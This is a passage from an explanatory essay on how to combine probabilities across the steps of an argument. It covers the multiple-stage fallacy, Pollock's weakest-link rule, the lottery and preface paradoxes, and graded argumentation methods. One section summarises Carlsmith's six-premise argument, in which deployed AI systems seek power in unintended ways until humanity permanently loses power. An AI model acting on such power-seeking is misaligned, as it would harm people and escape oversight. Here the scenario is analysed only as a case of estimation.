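That is about seven times Silver's product, although the estimate for each stage is the same. If Trump survives the first four stages, he is probably an effective campaigner, and his chance of surviving the last two rises to about 72 percent. The numbers are made up, and different numbers would fit the market price less well. But any numbers that let one hidden trait affect every stage would also raise the answer.

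Two later critiques, the New England Complex Systems Institute's *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* and Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, attribute the error to the assumption that the stages were independent. The institute adds that every candidate faces difficulties on the way to a nomination. If each had the same one chance in 64, the party would need 64 candidates for the probabilities to add up to 1. Anyone who thinks an outcome is improbable because it has to pass many stages should check how many the alternatives have to pass.

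In May 2016, Silver explained that his early figures were "subjective odds", or educated guesses, rather than the output of a statistical model. Hot Air's *Nate Silver ponders how he got Trump so wrong* (2016) quotes the passage. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a MetaFilter post, quotes his view that 2 or 5 percent had been too low and that 10 or 15 percent would have been entirely appropriate. On that view, Trump had been unlikely to win, but multiplying the step estimates had put his chances too low.

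Multiplying the step estimates gives too low an answer when the same strengths or dangers affect many steps in the same way, as they did for Trump. Related steps can also make the product too high, as when the contractor could pay only nine of his ten suppliers.

### Splitting a claim into more stages

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky treats Silver's forecast as an example of a general error, the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone lists stages that must all occur before an outcome, gives each one a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. Yudkowsky argues that people can make almost any outcome look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, including events that went on to happen. They can do this because their estimates tend towards the middle of the scale and they are reluctant to write down numbers that look overconfident.

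Suppose the correct probability of some outcome is 0.8, and an estimator refuses to give any stage more than 0.95. The table shows the average probability the stages would need for their product to equal 0.8, and the product she gets if she gives every stage 0.95.

| Number of stages | Needed at each stage | Her product at 0.95 each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.956 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.978 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.989 | 0.36 |
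| 50 | 0.996 | 0.08 |

The outcome is the same in every row. The rows differ only in the number of questions the estimator had to answer.

This differs from Silver's failure to learn from earlier stages, although the two often occur together. An estimator can imagine that all the earlier stages have happened and still be reluctant to write 0.99. *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that people who have read studies of overconfidence are especially at risk. The market price of 75 percent in March 2016 implied roughly an 80 percent chance that Trump would get enough delegates and a 90 percent chance that he would then survive the convention. A reader of those studies could have thought the 90 percent was reckless.

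Very high conditional probabilities are often reasonable. In Swinburne's example, a random sample of 90 widgets out of 100 turns out to be all red. Swinburne thinks 0.9 would be a fair estimate of the probability that all 100 are red. The chain rule breaks this into ten steps: the 91st widget is red, the 92nd is red given that the 91st was, and so on. For the product to be 0.9, the steps must average nearly 0.99. An estimator who never went above 0.95 would get at most about 0.60, which is hard to justify when all 90 sampled widgets were red.

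The school board member can test herself for this habit. She gave the permit a probability of 0.9. Suppose she now divides the process into four stages: the contractor files the application, the fire department approves it, the council approves it, and a clerk issues the permit by January. If she gives each stage 0.9, assuming the earlier ones happen, the permit gets only 0.66. Her two answers contradict each other, so she has to change one, but either could be wrong. Perhaps she should have given the stages 0.97 each, or perhaps listing them reminded her of the fire department, which she had forgotten when she gave her first answer.

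### Carlsmith's six premises and Soares's reply

The longest published argument over this fallacy concerns an estimate of the danger from AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, breaks the danger into six premises about what will happen by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, that plan in pursuit of objectives, and whose models of the world capture what gaining power over people would bring about.
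2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause great harm, for example more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
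6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, and his overall estimate was about 5 percent. He called this estimate highly unstable and warned that arguments with many steps may bias the people who estimate them. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent.

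Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, thought Carlsmith's 5 percent was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about every step end up near one half for each, so their answer for n steps is about 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three, the number of steps in a shorter version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between these figures, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method.

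His own estimates are a small example. For the three-step version he chose 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. He then guessed that using six steps would give a lower total, tried it, and got 69 percent. He took this as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy. The test involved only one person and rough numbers.

Carlsmith's estimates do not fit Soares's explanation very well. The short version of his argument had three steps instead of six, but it also came to about 5 percent. That takes an average of about 0.37 per step, compared with about 0.61 in the long version. If he had simply stayed close to one half at each step, shortening the argument should have raised his total from 1.5 to 12.5 percent. He may have adjusted the short version to match the long one, but a careful estimator should do that when two arguments describe the same outcome.

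Carlsmith had also restated his argument in a positive form, with premises about how things could go well. Soares replies that this form is disjunctive, meaning humanity survives if any one of several things happens. A habit of giving each premise a probability of one half then raises the estimated chance of survival, to 63 in 64 for six premises. He suggests testing an estimate with a conjunctive argument for the opposite conclusion. One such argument is that humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and careful. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent would estimate a 22.5 percent chance of survival.

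Carlsmith found the example helpful but answered that survival does not require all three conditions, since people might have fewer than 20 years and succeed anyway. Swinburne made the same objection to Plantinga. If humanity had a 30 percent chance of surviving when at least one of the three conditions failed, its total chance by the law of total probability would be 0.225 + 0.3 × 0.775, or about 46 percent, which is about twice the product.

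Soares and Carlsmith came closer to agreement about related premises. Soares argues that if the future matches the first few stages of someone's list, the process that produced the list was probably reliable, so the remaining stages deserve much more confidence. Carlsmith agrees, and says he has considered changing his estimate for the fifth premise, because a world in which AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage may well be one in which they can go further. But he doubts that all the premises are related. How hard it is to make AI systems safe seems to him largely unrelated to how soon they arrive, except that the same people may turn out to be right about both.

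### Whether multiplying is a fallacy

The chain rule is an identity, true of any claims, so an estimator who conditions properly and gives accurate numbers will get the right probability that all the steps hold. Yudkowsky therefore goes too far when he concludes that nobody should reason this way at all and calls it "a doomed methodology." *Multiple stage fallacy* itself relies on the chain rule when it splits the market's 75 percent into 80 percent and 90 percent.

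Refusing to break an argument down can hide how much it requires. Carlsmith imagines someone predicting that you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. This prediction is a conjunction, and anyone judging it should separate the parts. In experiments, people often rate a detailed story as more probable than one of its parts, so they may overrate an argument presented whole. Carlsmith thinks that arguments differ in how conjunctive they are, and that it takes skill to choose steps that show this. When one hidden factor connects several steps, he recommends making it a separate step, such as whether Trump is a really effective campaigner.

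A conclusion can be true even when a step fails, and the identity doesn't account for this. It gives the probability that all the steps hold, but the board wants to know whether the school will open. How much the difference matters depends on the argument. Carlsmith doubts that scenarios outside his premises account for even half of the danger he is trying to estimate, so he would at most double his 5 percent to include them. In the contractor's case, the difference could decide whether the board signs.

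The objection about related steps, by contrast, applies only to multiplying unconditional estimates. The chain rule avoids the problem by using the probability of each step given the earlier ones. Those conditional probabilities are hard to estimate, though. In August 2015, Silver would have had to imagine that Trump had already won in Iowa or New Hampshire and survived months of scrutiny, and then work out what else would probably be true of such a candidate.

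The claim that people are reluctant to assign probabilities near 1 is empirical, so no theorem can refute it, but Silver's forecast and Soares's two totals are weak evidence for it. Even if most estimators are reluctant, a particular low product may still be right, because some outcomes do require many unlikely things to happen. An estimator with the opposite habit, who writes 0.99 for any step she cannot fault, will get products that are too high.

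The habit of giving every step the same probability matters most when the person presenting an argument decides how finely to divide it. A contractor who lists forty conditions for a plan's success instead of ten may be describing the same plan in more detail, which doesn't make it riskier. But a board member who gives every condition a probability of 0.9 will put the plan's chance of success at 0.35 with the short list and 0.015 with the long one, so the contractor will soon learn to submit the short list.

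## The weakest-link rule and the paradoxes it faces

Under the weakest-link rule, a plan with forty conditions at 0.9 scores 0.9, the same as a plan with ten, so the contractor gains nothing by shortening his list. This looks like a mistake, because the longer plan has more separate ways to fail. The philosopher John Pollock argued that it is not one, because the strength of an argument is not a probability and so need not fall as the argument gains premises.

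### How Pollock states the rule

In a deductive argument, the premises guarantee the conclusion. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, sets the strength of such an argument at the lowest degree of justification among its premises. A degree of justification measures how well a person's reasons support a belief. Most everyday arguments are defeasible, which means they contain an inference that new information could overturn. Someone who sees a red-looking wall has good reason to think it is red, until she learns that a red lamp is shining on it. Pollock sets the strength of a defeasible argument at that of its weakest premise or inference.

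Suppose an argument has premises at 0.95 and 0.9 and an inference at 0.8. Its conclusion gets 0.8. If that conclusion becomes a premise in a second argument, where the other premise and the inference are both at 0.85, the second conclusion also gets 0.8. Multiplying would give 0.68 after the first argument and 0.49 after the second. (Pollock's own scale starts at zero and has no upper limit, but any scale will do, because the minimum depends only on the order of the numbers.)

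The weakest-link rule applies when no other argument bears on the conclusion. Pollock treats counterarguments separately, and he changed his mind about them several times, as Prakken and Horty describe in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*. He still defended the weakest-link rule in one of his last papers, *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification*.

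The idea is much older than Pollock. Medieval logicians taught that the conclusion follows the weaker part, a maxim usually traced to Aristotle's pupil Theophrastus. For example, if one premise is about all whales and the other is about only some, the conclusion can be about only some. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid applied the idea to evidence. Pardo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Weakest link, prioritized default logic and principles in argumentation*, quote him as writing that the last conclusion of a chain can have no more evidence than the chain's weakest link.

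Reid's remark and probability theory set the same upper limit. Nicholas Rescher's *Plausible Reasoning* (1976) adds a lower limit by making a conclusion that follows from a consistent set of premises at least as plausible as the least plausible of them. Rescher was rating how far to trust claims, given the authority of their sources, and did not mean the ratings as probabilities. Walton's rule for linked premises belongs to the same tradition. Pollock's rule makes the two limits equal, and the dispute is about the lower one.

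### The bridge engineer

Pollock's main argument for the floor has three premises:

1. A person who deduces a conclusion from justified beliefs is justified in believing it, however many premises she uses.
2. If degrees of justification behaved like probabilities, a hundred independent premises at 0.99 would give their conjunction only 0.37.
3. Nobody is justified in believing a claim at 0.37.

Degrees of justification therefore do not behave like probabilities. The second premise is arithmetic and the third is hard to deny, so the argument depends on the first. Pollock supports the first premise with the example of an engineer who computes the size of a girder from a hundred independent measurements and uses them all without hesitation.

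The minimum then follows if the first premise holds wherever the threshold for justification lies. If the threshold is exactly the weakest premise's degree of justification, every premise meets it, so the conclusion must meet it too and can't be weaker than that premise. Pollock takes it as clear that a conjunction also can't be stronger than its weakest part.

But the engineer's example gives little support to the first premise. Suppose each of the hundred measurements has a 1 percent chance of being badly wrong, and one bad measurement is enough to make the girder too weak. About 63 in every hundred bridges would then have a weak girder, and engineers would soon stop building that way. Bridges stand up because the measurements are more reliable than that or because the design leaves a margin for error. If each measurement has a 0.9999 probability of being right, the probability that all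 hundred are right is 0.99. If the girder is thick enough to tolerate several errors, the conclusion can be true even when some premises are false, as can the conclusion in Adams and Levine's survey that more than 900 of a thousand people are Democrats. In both cases the ordinary laws of probability make the conclusion very probable, so the engineer's confidence gives no reason to abandon them.

### Fermat's theorem and the speed of thought

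Pollock also argues from mathematics. Probability theory gives every necessary truth a probability of 1. If degrees of justification were probabilities, people would have been fully justified in believing Fermat's last theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it, even with no argument in its favour.

This is a good objection to the claim that justification obeys every law of probability, because real people have not worked out everything that follows from what they believe. But it has little bearing on the contractor's case. His ten conditions are ordinary claims about permits and steel, and the board can see without knowing any undiscovered theorems that ten such claims are less likely to all be true than two. Pollock asks why justification should resemble probability in this way if it doesn't in others. One answer is that people use justified beliefs to make decisions, and a decision that needs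 all ten conditions goes wrong whenever one of them fails.

Pollock's most original argument is about speed. People work out how strong their beliefs are without conscious calculation, and Pollock compares this to vision, which turns light on the retina into a picture of a room in about half a second. To multiply these strengths, the mind would first have to check whether the beliefs were independent. Suppose someone infers "P and Q" and also "Q and P", then joins the two. The result adds no information, so it should be as strong as before, but multiplying would square its strength. To avoid this, the mind would have to recognise whenever two beliefs are equivalent. By Church's theorem, no algorithm can do this for all statements of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". An algorithm exists for simpler statements, but it can take too long to be useful. Taking the minimum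 requires no such check, because the minimum of a number and itself is the same number.

Lasonen-Aarnio (2009), in *Is There a Viable Account of Well-Founded Belief?*, finds a related difficulty. Suppose the strength of a belief depends only on how the believer reached it. A record of the believer's reasoning then gives a strength for each belief, but not the conditional probabilities that the chain rule needs. Assuming independence by default gives wrong answers for related beliefs, such as the beliefs that it will snow and that it will be freezing. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that the weakest-link rule is the most workable option for such a theory, but then argues that it fails too.

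These difficulties are real for a mind that must score its beliefs in half a second, but they don't favor the minimum over other quick rules. Adding up the premises' uncertainties is just as quick and also needs no check for independence. Subtracting that sum from 1 gives a score that can be too low for the conjunction but never too high. The minimum can be far too high, because it equals the conjunction's probability only when the premises are dependent in the most favorable way. A school board also has time to check for dependence, and can spend an afternoon finding out whether the ten suppliers use the same railway.

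To reach defeasible arguments, Pollock turns each doubtful inference into a premise. Suppose P. Then, defeasibly, Q. Dropping the supposition leaves the claim "if P, then Q", which rests on no premises, so its strength can depend only on the strength of the inference. He holds that any defeasible argument can be rewritten so that its doubtful inferences all appear in this form and the remaining steps are deductive. The extension therefore stands or falls with the rule for deduction. (Prakken and Horty report that Pollock stopped using this kind of suppositional reasoning in his later work.)

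### A million tickets

The weakest-link rule rates a conclusion by the weakest premise or inference in its chain, so if all of them pass the threshold for acceptance, the conclusion does too. Lasonen-Aarnio shows that this commits the rule's defenders to a closure principle, on which a person is justified in believing whatever she competently deduces from justified beliefs, however long the deduction. A special case is closure under conjunction, which says that someone who may accept each of several claims may accept all of them together.

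Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, challenges this principle. A fair lottery has a million tickets and exactly one winner. Ticket 1 has a 0.999999 probability of losing, which is higher than almost any threshold for acceptance, so it seems reasonable to believe that it will lose. The same is true of every other ticket. By the weakest-link rule, "no ticket will win" also gets 0.999999. But one ticket must win, so the true probability is 0. Each ticket adds an uncertainty of one in a million, and because no two tickets can both win, these uncertainties add up in full to 1, which is the worst case of dependence.

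Pollock answers that nobody is justified in believing that ticket 1 will lose. The odds give a good argument that it will lose. But there is also an argument that it will win, because some ticket must win and, by the same reasoning, tickets 2 to 1,000,000 will all lose. The weakest premise in each argument has a probability of 0.999999, so the two arguments are equally strong and cancel each other out. The same happens for every ticket, which Pollock calls collective defeat. This removes the contradiction because the believer no longer accepts any of the million claims that a particular ticket will lose.

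Collective defeat depends on the weakest-link rule, which it is meant to protect. The argument that ticket 1 will win relies on 999,999 premises, and the probability that all of them are true is one in a million. Only the weakest-link rule makes this argument as strong as the argument that ticket 1 will lose, whose conclusion is almost certain. If both were scored by probability, the second would be far stronger.

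Collective defeat also needs a limit. Together, the million claims that each ticket will lose imply that no ticket will win, and so that the newspaper's description of the lottery is false. Nobody should stop believing the newspaper for that reason. Pollock says that his 1987 analysis got this case wrong, and that the case led him to develop a new analysis. In the new one, the argument against the newspaper's description fails because it needs all million claims, and these already defeat each other.

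Lotteries with unequal odds led Pollock to a further change. In one, ticket 1 has a one in a million chance of winning and each of nine other tickets has a chance of about 0.111. The argument that ticket 1 will win depends on premises with a probability of only 0.889 each, so it is too weak to cancel the argument that ticket 1 will lose. In another lottery, ticket 1 has the same chance, but there are 9,999 other tickets, each with a chance of about one in ten thousand. (Pollock prints 0.000011 for these, but the chances would then add up to only 0.11.) Here the counterargument is almost as strong as the argument it opposes. Pollock thinks the belief that ticket 1 will lose is less justified in this lottery, and he concludes that a weaker counterargument should reduce the strength of the argument it opposes, which his formula does by subtracting the counterargument's strength.

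Yet ticket 1 is equally unlikely to win in both lotteries, so a buyer who wants the same prize should pay the same for it in both. Pollock can reply that he never meant degrees of justification to be prices for bets. That reply keeps his theory consistent, but it makes his numbers less useful to a school board deciding whether to risk money on the contractor.

### An author who expects mistakes

In David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, an author has checked every claim in her book and believes each of them. In the preface she apologises for the mistakes that surely remain. Both attitudes seem reasonable, but her claims and her admission that some are mistaken can't all be true. Unlike the lottery paradox, this one doesn't depend on a guarantee that a belief is false.

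Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims and she is 99 percent sure of each. The probability that all are true is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 0.05, and she should expect three mistakes. The table shows how this depends on the length of the book.

| Claims at 0.99 each | Weakest link | Probability that all are true | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 1 |
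| 300 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 3 |
| 459 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 4.6 |

In the last row, the author is slightly more than 99 percent sure that the book contains a mistake, so she is at least as sure of the apology as of any claim in the book. With 300 claims, she is 95 percent sure of the apology. If her threshold for belief is 0.95, she accepts the 300 claims and the apology, and the weakest-link rule gives the conjunction of all 301 a score of 0.95, even though that conjunction is a contradiction.

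Collective defeat would also remove this contradiction, but it would leave most people without justification for most of their beliefs. If the author lost her justification for every claim in the book because some claim is probably false, other people would lose theirs in the same way, since nearly everyone has good reason to think that some belief of theirs is false. Lasonen-Aarnio calls this the sceptical result and describes how Pollock tries to avoid it by using a difference between the preface and the standard lottery.

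The difference lies in the argument against a single claim. To show that claim 1 is false, a critic would argue that the book contains a mistake and that the other 299 claims are true. His evidence for a mistake is that 95 percent of such books contain one. But among books whose other 299 claims are true, only 1 percent contain a mistake. Pollock requires people to reason from the most specific statistics that fit what they believe. In his example, an insurer who knows that Helen is a reckless driver may not set her premium by the accident rate of women in general. Likewise, a critic who believes the other 299 claims must use the 1 percent figure, so he loses his evidence for a mistake. In the lottery, however, the rules guarantee a winner, and believing that 999,999 tickets will lose doesn't weaken that guarantee.

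The author can therefore keep all 300 claims. But by closure, she is then also justified in believing that they are all true, so she can't be justified in apologising for a mistake. She has to delete the apology, even though 95 percent of books like hers contain an error. A theory that rules out such a well-supported statement is wrong somewhere, and closure is the most obvious candidate.

Lasonen-Aarnio's main objection is that the distinction protecting the author also treats similar lotteries differently for no good reason. In a draw with a hundred tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 1 percent chance of winning. Each card in a batch of 300 scratch cards can have the same chance, independently of the others. By Pollock's distinction, the card holder is justified in believing that she will lose, but the ticket holder is not, because the hundred beliefs about tickets together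 contradict a known fact and the 300 beliefs about cards don't. That difference hardly seems relevant to someone holding one card. The 300 beliefs are also unsafe to rely on together, even though they are consistent. The weakest-link rule gives "none of the 300 cards will win" a score of 0.99, but a shop that relied on this and kept no money for prizes would owe a prize it couldn't pay 95 percent of the time.

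### Giving up closure under conjunction

Kyburg himself accepted that each ticket will lose but refused to accept that all of them will. He thought it was a mistake to insist on joining every accepted claim to every other, and he called this mistake "conjunctivitis". On this view, the author can likewise keep believing each claim in her book without believing that the whole book is correct.

In his later paper, Pollock points out that this response affects much more than the word "and". By the same reasoning, any valid inference that needs two or more premises can lead from acceptable premises to an unacceptable conclusion. One example is modus ponens, which infers "Q" from "P" and "if P, then Q". If the threshold is 0.95 and both premises have a probability of exactly 0.95, the conclusion's probability may be as low as 0.90. A person who gives up closure may therefore accept that the permit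 has arrived and that if it has arrived the work can start, and still not be entitled to accept that the work can start. That sounds absurd, and it is a real objection to giving up closure.

Giving up closure matters little for short arguments from strong premises, though. Kyburg's rule subtracts the uncertainty of every premise used, so the reasoner can calculate how much certainty she has lost at each step. She can't keep deducing indefinitely without checking how much uncertainty has accumulated. Closure would let her skip that check, and she could then end up accepting an improbable conclusion, as in the preface paradox.

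Someone who keeps closure must either give up a great many ordinary beliefs or claim that long books are free of error. The case for dropping it is stronger still for a judge who is scoring an argument, because she doesn't have to sort claims into accepted and unaccepted at every stage. She can carry the probabilities to the end and compare only the last one with her threshold. (Juries that find each element of a charge proved separately do sort at every stage, so the problem has practical consequences for them.)

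### The last link

Researchers later adopted Pollock's minimum in formal argumentation, a branch of computer science that studies how programs can reason with rules that have exceptions. The rules, called defaults, have the form "if a, then normally b", and each has a priority, with higher numbers for stronger rules. A program chains defaults into arguments. When two arguments reach opposite conclusions, the program must compare their strengths to decide which one successfully attacks the other.

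One common example is about a Scot who loves fitness. Suppose the rules are:

- Someone born in Scotland is normally Scottish (priority 1).
- A Scot normally likes whisky (priority 3).
- A fitness lover normally doesn't like whisky (priority 2).

A man was born in Scotland and loves fitness. Under the weakest-link rule, the argument that he likes whisky has strength 1 because its first step has strength 1, so it loses to the argument that he doesn't like whisky because he loves fitness, which has strength 2. The last-link rule gives an argument the priority of its final default only, so the whisky argument has strength 3 and wins.

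The last-link rule seems wrong for this question, because it can rate an argument as strong when its final step is strong but its early steps are doubtful. But it has defenders, particularly where the rules are norms. In another standard example, someone who snores in a library misbehaves, someone who misbehaves should be denied access, and a professor should not be denied access. According to Pardo and colleagues, Sanjay Modgil and Henry Prakken favour weakest link for questions of fact but lean towards last link here. They argue that once the library has accepted that the professor misbehaved, the conflict is between two norms, and the strength of the evidence of snoring should not decide which norm matters more.

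Pardo and colleagues answer with a case in which a zombie has slapped Rob. The slap gives him at least a 10 percent chance of infection, and nothing more is known about the risk. One norm forbids killing him (priority 2), and another requires killing him if he is infected (priority 3). The program recommends killing Rob under the last-link rule, because the final norm is strong, but under the weakest-link rule it recommends locking him up rather than killing him. A strong norm can't make up for weak evidence that it applies, at least when the action is irreversible.

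Phan Minh Dung, who founded much of this field, defends last link on a different ground. He argues that confirming a conclusion the program has already reached should not change its other conclusions. Weakest link violates this principle in the whisky example, where the program concludes that the man is Scottish and that he doesn't like whisky. If his passport then confirms that he is Scottish, the argument that he likes whisky no longer needs its doubtful first step. It rises from 1 to 3, and the program now concludes that he likes whisky. Last link gives the same answer before and after.

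This change of mind is an advantage for someone judging evidence. She had accepted on weak grounds that the man was Scottish, and now she has strong grounds. If checking the most doubtful step left the score unchanged, she would have no reason to check it.

### Where versions of weakest link disagree

Even people who prefer weakest link have to decide how to apply it to arguments that share a step. Suppose an old invoice suggests that the school's steel is coming from Duluth (priority 1). According to the railway timetable, steel from Duluth normally arrives by March (priority 3). A roofer remembers that it normally arrives later (priority 2). Both arguments begin with the invoice, so Pollock's minimum gives both a strength of 1, and the program allows two possible outcomes.

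The tie is unreasonable because the doubt about the invoice affects both sides equally. A version called disjoint weakest link removes the steps that the two arguments share and compares the rest. That leaves 3 against 2, so the timetable wins.

This version also fails in a second case. One tip is that the steel will come on Monday and another is that the glass will, both with priority 1. The site has a single crane, so if the steel comes on Monday the glass normally doesn't, and vice versa. Both of these rules have priority 2. Both versions of the minimum allow the program to accept both tips. The argument "the steel is coming, so the glass isn't" contains a tip, so its strength is 1, and the tip about the glass is strong enough to counter it. The tip about the steel counters the opposite argument in the same way.

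Researchers compare these results with Gerhard Brewka's prioritised default logic, which applies rules one at a time, always choosing the strongest applicable rule that causes no contradiction. This method never accepts both tips. If it starts with the tip about the steel, the crane rule becomes applicable. That rule is stronger than the tip about the glass, so the method applies it next and concludes that the glass won't come.

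In *Weakest Link in Formal Argumentation* (2023), Chen, Pardo and colleagues proposed a third version to reproduce this behaviour. Their version, called lookahead weakest link, can cancel an argument's attack if a longer argument built on it attacks the same target. The tip about the glass attacks "the steel is coming, so the glass isn't", but so does the longer argument built on it, "the glass is coming, so the steel isn't". The tip therefore loses its attack and can no longer defend itself, which rules out accepting both tips.

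| Case | Simple minimum | Disjoint | Lookahead | Prioritised default logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scot who loves fitness | No whisky | No whisky | No whisky | No whisky |
| Steel from Duluth | Either outcome | By March | By March | By March |
| Two deliveries, one crane | Steel, glass or both | Steel, glass or both | Steel or glass | Steel or glass |

Chen and colleagues called lookahead the closest approximation to Brewka's logic and proved that no exact match can satisfy all of Dung's principles. One of these principles, context independence, requires that whether one argument attacks another depends only on the rules in those two arguments. In the crane example, the program has to treat the same two arguments differently depending on which other rules are available, so any system that reproduces Brewka's results by ordinary attacks must break this principle.

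Two years later Pardo and colleagues dropped lookahead, because an argument could escape an attack that succeeded against one of its own parts. They replaced it with an attack relation built directly from the results of Brewka's logic. They proved that this relation and Pollock's simple minimum both allow every outcome that Brewka's logic allows, but also some that it doesn't. Other researchers had shown that disjoint weakest link matches Brewka's logic exactly if no two rules have the same priority. When there are ties, it can miss some of Brewka's outcomes, and finding an exact match remains an open problem. The simple and disjoint versions satisfy the same principles on Dung's list, although they give different answers about the steel from Duluth. Pardo and colleagues suspect that the list was designed with last link in mind, and ask for principles that suit weakest link better.

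These refinements settle which of two conflicting arguments should win, but none of them makes an argument weaker because it is long. A program can order arguments by their weakest rule without calculating the probability that all the rules hold.

### Ranking arguments and choosing what to check

The minimum works well when people can say which claims are stronger but not by how much. If a judge replaces priorities 1, 2 and 3 with 10, 50 and 51, the minimum still ranks every argument in the same order. Multiplication doesn't guarantee this, so a judge who has only ranks should not multiply them. On the first scale, for example, the product places two steps of priority 2 above a single step of priority 3 because 4 is more than 3, but that comparison is meaningless when the numbers show only rank.

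The weakest link is also a sensible place to attack, as Walton advised for linked premises. Take a chain of nine independent steps at 0.99 and one at 0.6, whose product is 0.55. If the judge confirms the step at 0.6, the product rises to 0.91, whereas confirming any other step barely changes it. So when all checks take the same effort, she would check the same step first whether she used the minimum or the product. But the minimum doesn't help her with the contractor's argument, where all ten conditions are equally doubtful and the danger comes from their number.

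Using the rule to rank arguments of different lengths is riskier. Suppose a rival contractor offers a plan with two conditions, whose probabilities are 0.85 and 0.99. Both hold with a probability of at least 0.84, however they are related. The first contractor's ten conditions, each with a probability of 0.9, all hold with a probability of 0.35 if they are independent. The weakest-link rule ranks the first contractor's plan higher because 0.9 is more than 0.85. That ranking would be right only if the ten conditions nearly always failed together.

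The rule also gives no credit for partial checking. Suppose the board investigates the ten conditions one at a time and finds that each holds. The product rises from 0.35 to 0.39 after the first check, to 0.59 after the fifth and to 0.90 after the ninth. The minimum stays at 0.9 through the first nine checks and rises to 1 at the tenth, so a board that judged its inspections by the minimum would conclude that the first nine were wasted.

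## How graded argument strength responds to length

The weakest-link rule and the product rule use only an argument's own steps. Other methods in formal argumentation place arguments in a network and score each one from the arguments that attack or support it. This score, called a graded strength, replaces a verdict of accepted or rejected. Every argument starts with an initial weight, often called a "base score", which rates it before anyone has replied. Attackers then lower its strength and supporters raise it. The school board could run the contractor's argument through such a method, but the score would depend heavily on how someone drew the network.

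### Methods that count only attacks

The weighted h-categoriser divides an argument's initial weight w by one plus the total strength of its attackers:

strength = w / (1 + s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

If an argument has no attackers, its initial weight is divided by 1 and so stays the same. If the board enters the contractor's argument as one node with a weight of 0.9, and the rival firm raises no objection, the strength is 0.9 whether the argument has ten conditions or forty. If the board multiplies the probabilities of the ten conditions itself and enters 0.349, the strength is 0.349. Most methods of this kind work the same way. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) states as a general principle that an argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its initial weight.

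The initial weight therefore has to account for an argument's length. In *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation*, Oren and Yun (2025) describe this weight as the trustworthiness of an argument or the certainty of its premises. They argue that people struggle to give an exact figure and often confuse it with the argument's final strength after other arguments are taken into account. They propose asking people for a range of final strengths and using a program to find initial weights that would produce them. This can expose ranges that contradict each other, but it can't show whether a person who answered "about 0.9" had considered that the argument had ten conditions.

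The h-categoriser also responds weakly to a refutation. If the rival proves that the soil is contaminated, that attacking argument has a strength of 1, and the contractor's argument falls from 0.9 to 0.45. It should fall to 0, because it needs clean soil. A single attacker cannot remove more than half of an argument's initial weight.

The board could make the argument's strength depend on its length by entering each doubt, such as "the permit will be late", as an attacker. If the argument has a weight of 1 and ten attackers at 0.1 each, its strength is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. With forty attackers, it is 0.2. The strength falls as conditions are added, but it isn't the probability that they all hold. For a single condition with a probability of 0.9, the formula gives 0.91.

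### Methods that count supporters

*Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) names DF-QuAD and quadratic energy as two of the most popular methods that use both attackers and supporters. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, set out the definition of DF-QuAD. It first combines all the supporters into one number:

support = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₙ)

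It combines the attackers in the same way. If support exceeds attack by d, a claim with initial weight w rises to w + (1 − w)d. If attack exceeds support by d, the claim falls to w(1 − d).

Suppose the board enters "the school will open on time" into DF-QuAD at 0.5, with the ten conditions as supporters at 0.9. One condition raises the claim to 0.95, two raise it to 0.995, and all ten raise it to 0.99999999995. Each added condition makes the school look more certain to open, even though it is one more thing that has to go right. Even if each condition has a probability of only 0.1, DF-QuAD gives the claim 0.83, while the probability that all ten hold is one in ten billion if they are independent.

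Arranging the steps in a chain gives the same result. If each step has an initial weight of 0.9 and supports the next, the first step has an uncertainty of 0.1, the second 0.01, and the tenth 0.0000000001. If the tenth step supports the claim about the school, the claim again ends at 0.99999999995. When steps support one another, DF-QuAD multiplies their uncertainties, whereas the product rule multiplies their probabilities. In any tree that contains only supports, the uncertainty of the top claim is therefore the product of the initial uncertainties of all the nodes, whatever the tree's shape.

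Quadratic energy behaves more moderately. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) defines it as adding the supporters' strengths into a total E, then raising the claim by (1 − w) × E²/(1 + E²). One supporter at 0.9 raises the school from 0.5 to 0.72, and ten raise it to 0.994. In a chain, steps after the first have little effect, and ten steps give 0.74. Distance matters more in the method described by *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (2018), which adds the weights of all direct and indirect supporters, each divided by the factorial of its distance from the claim. A supporter ten steps away therefore adds almost nothing. None of these methods lowers a claim because its chain of support is long.

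### Ten reasons, or one reason with ten parts

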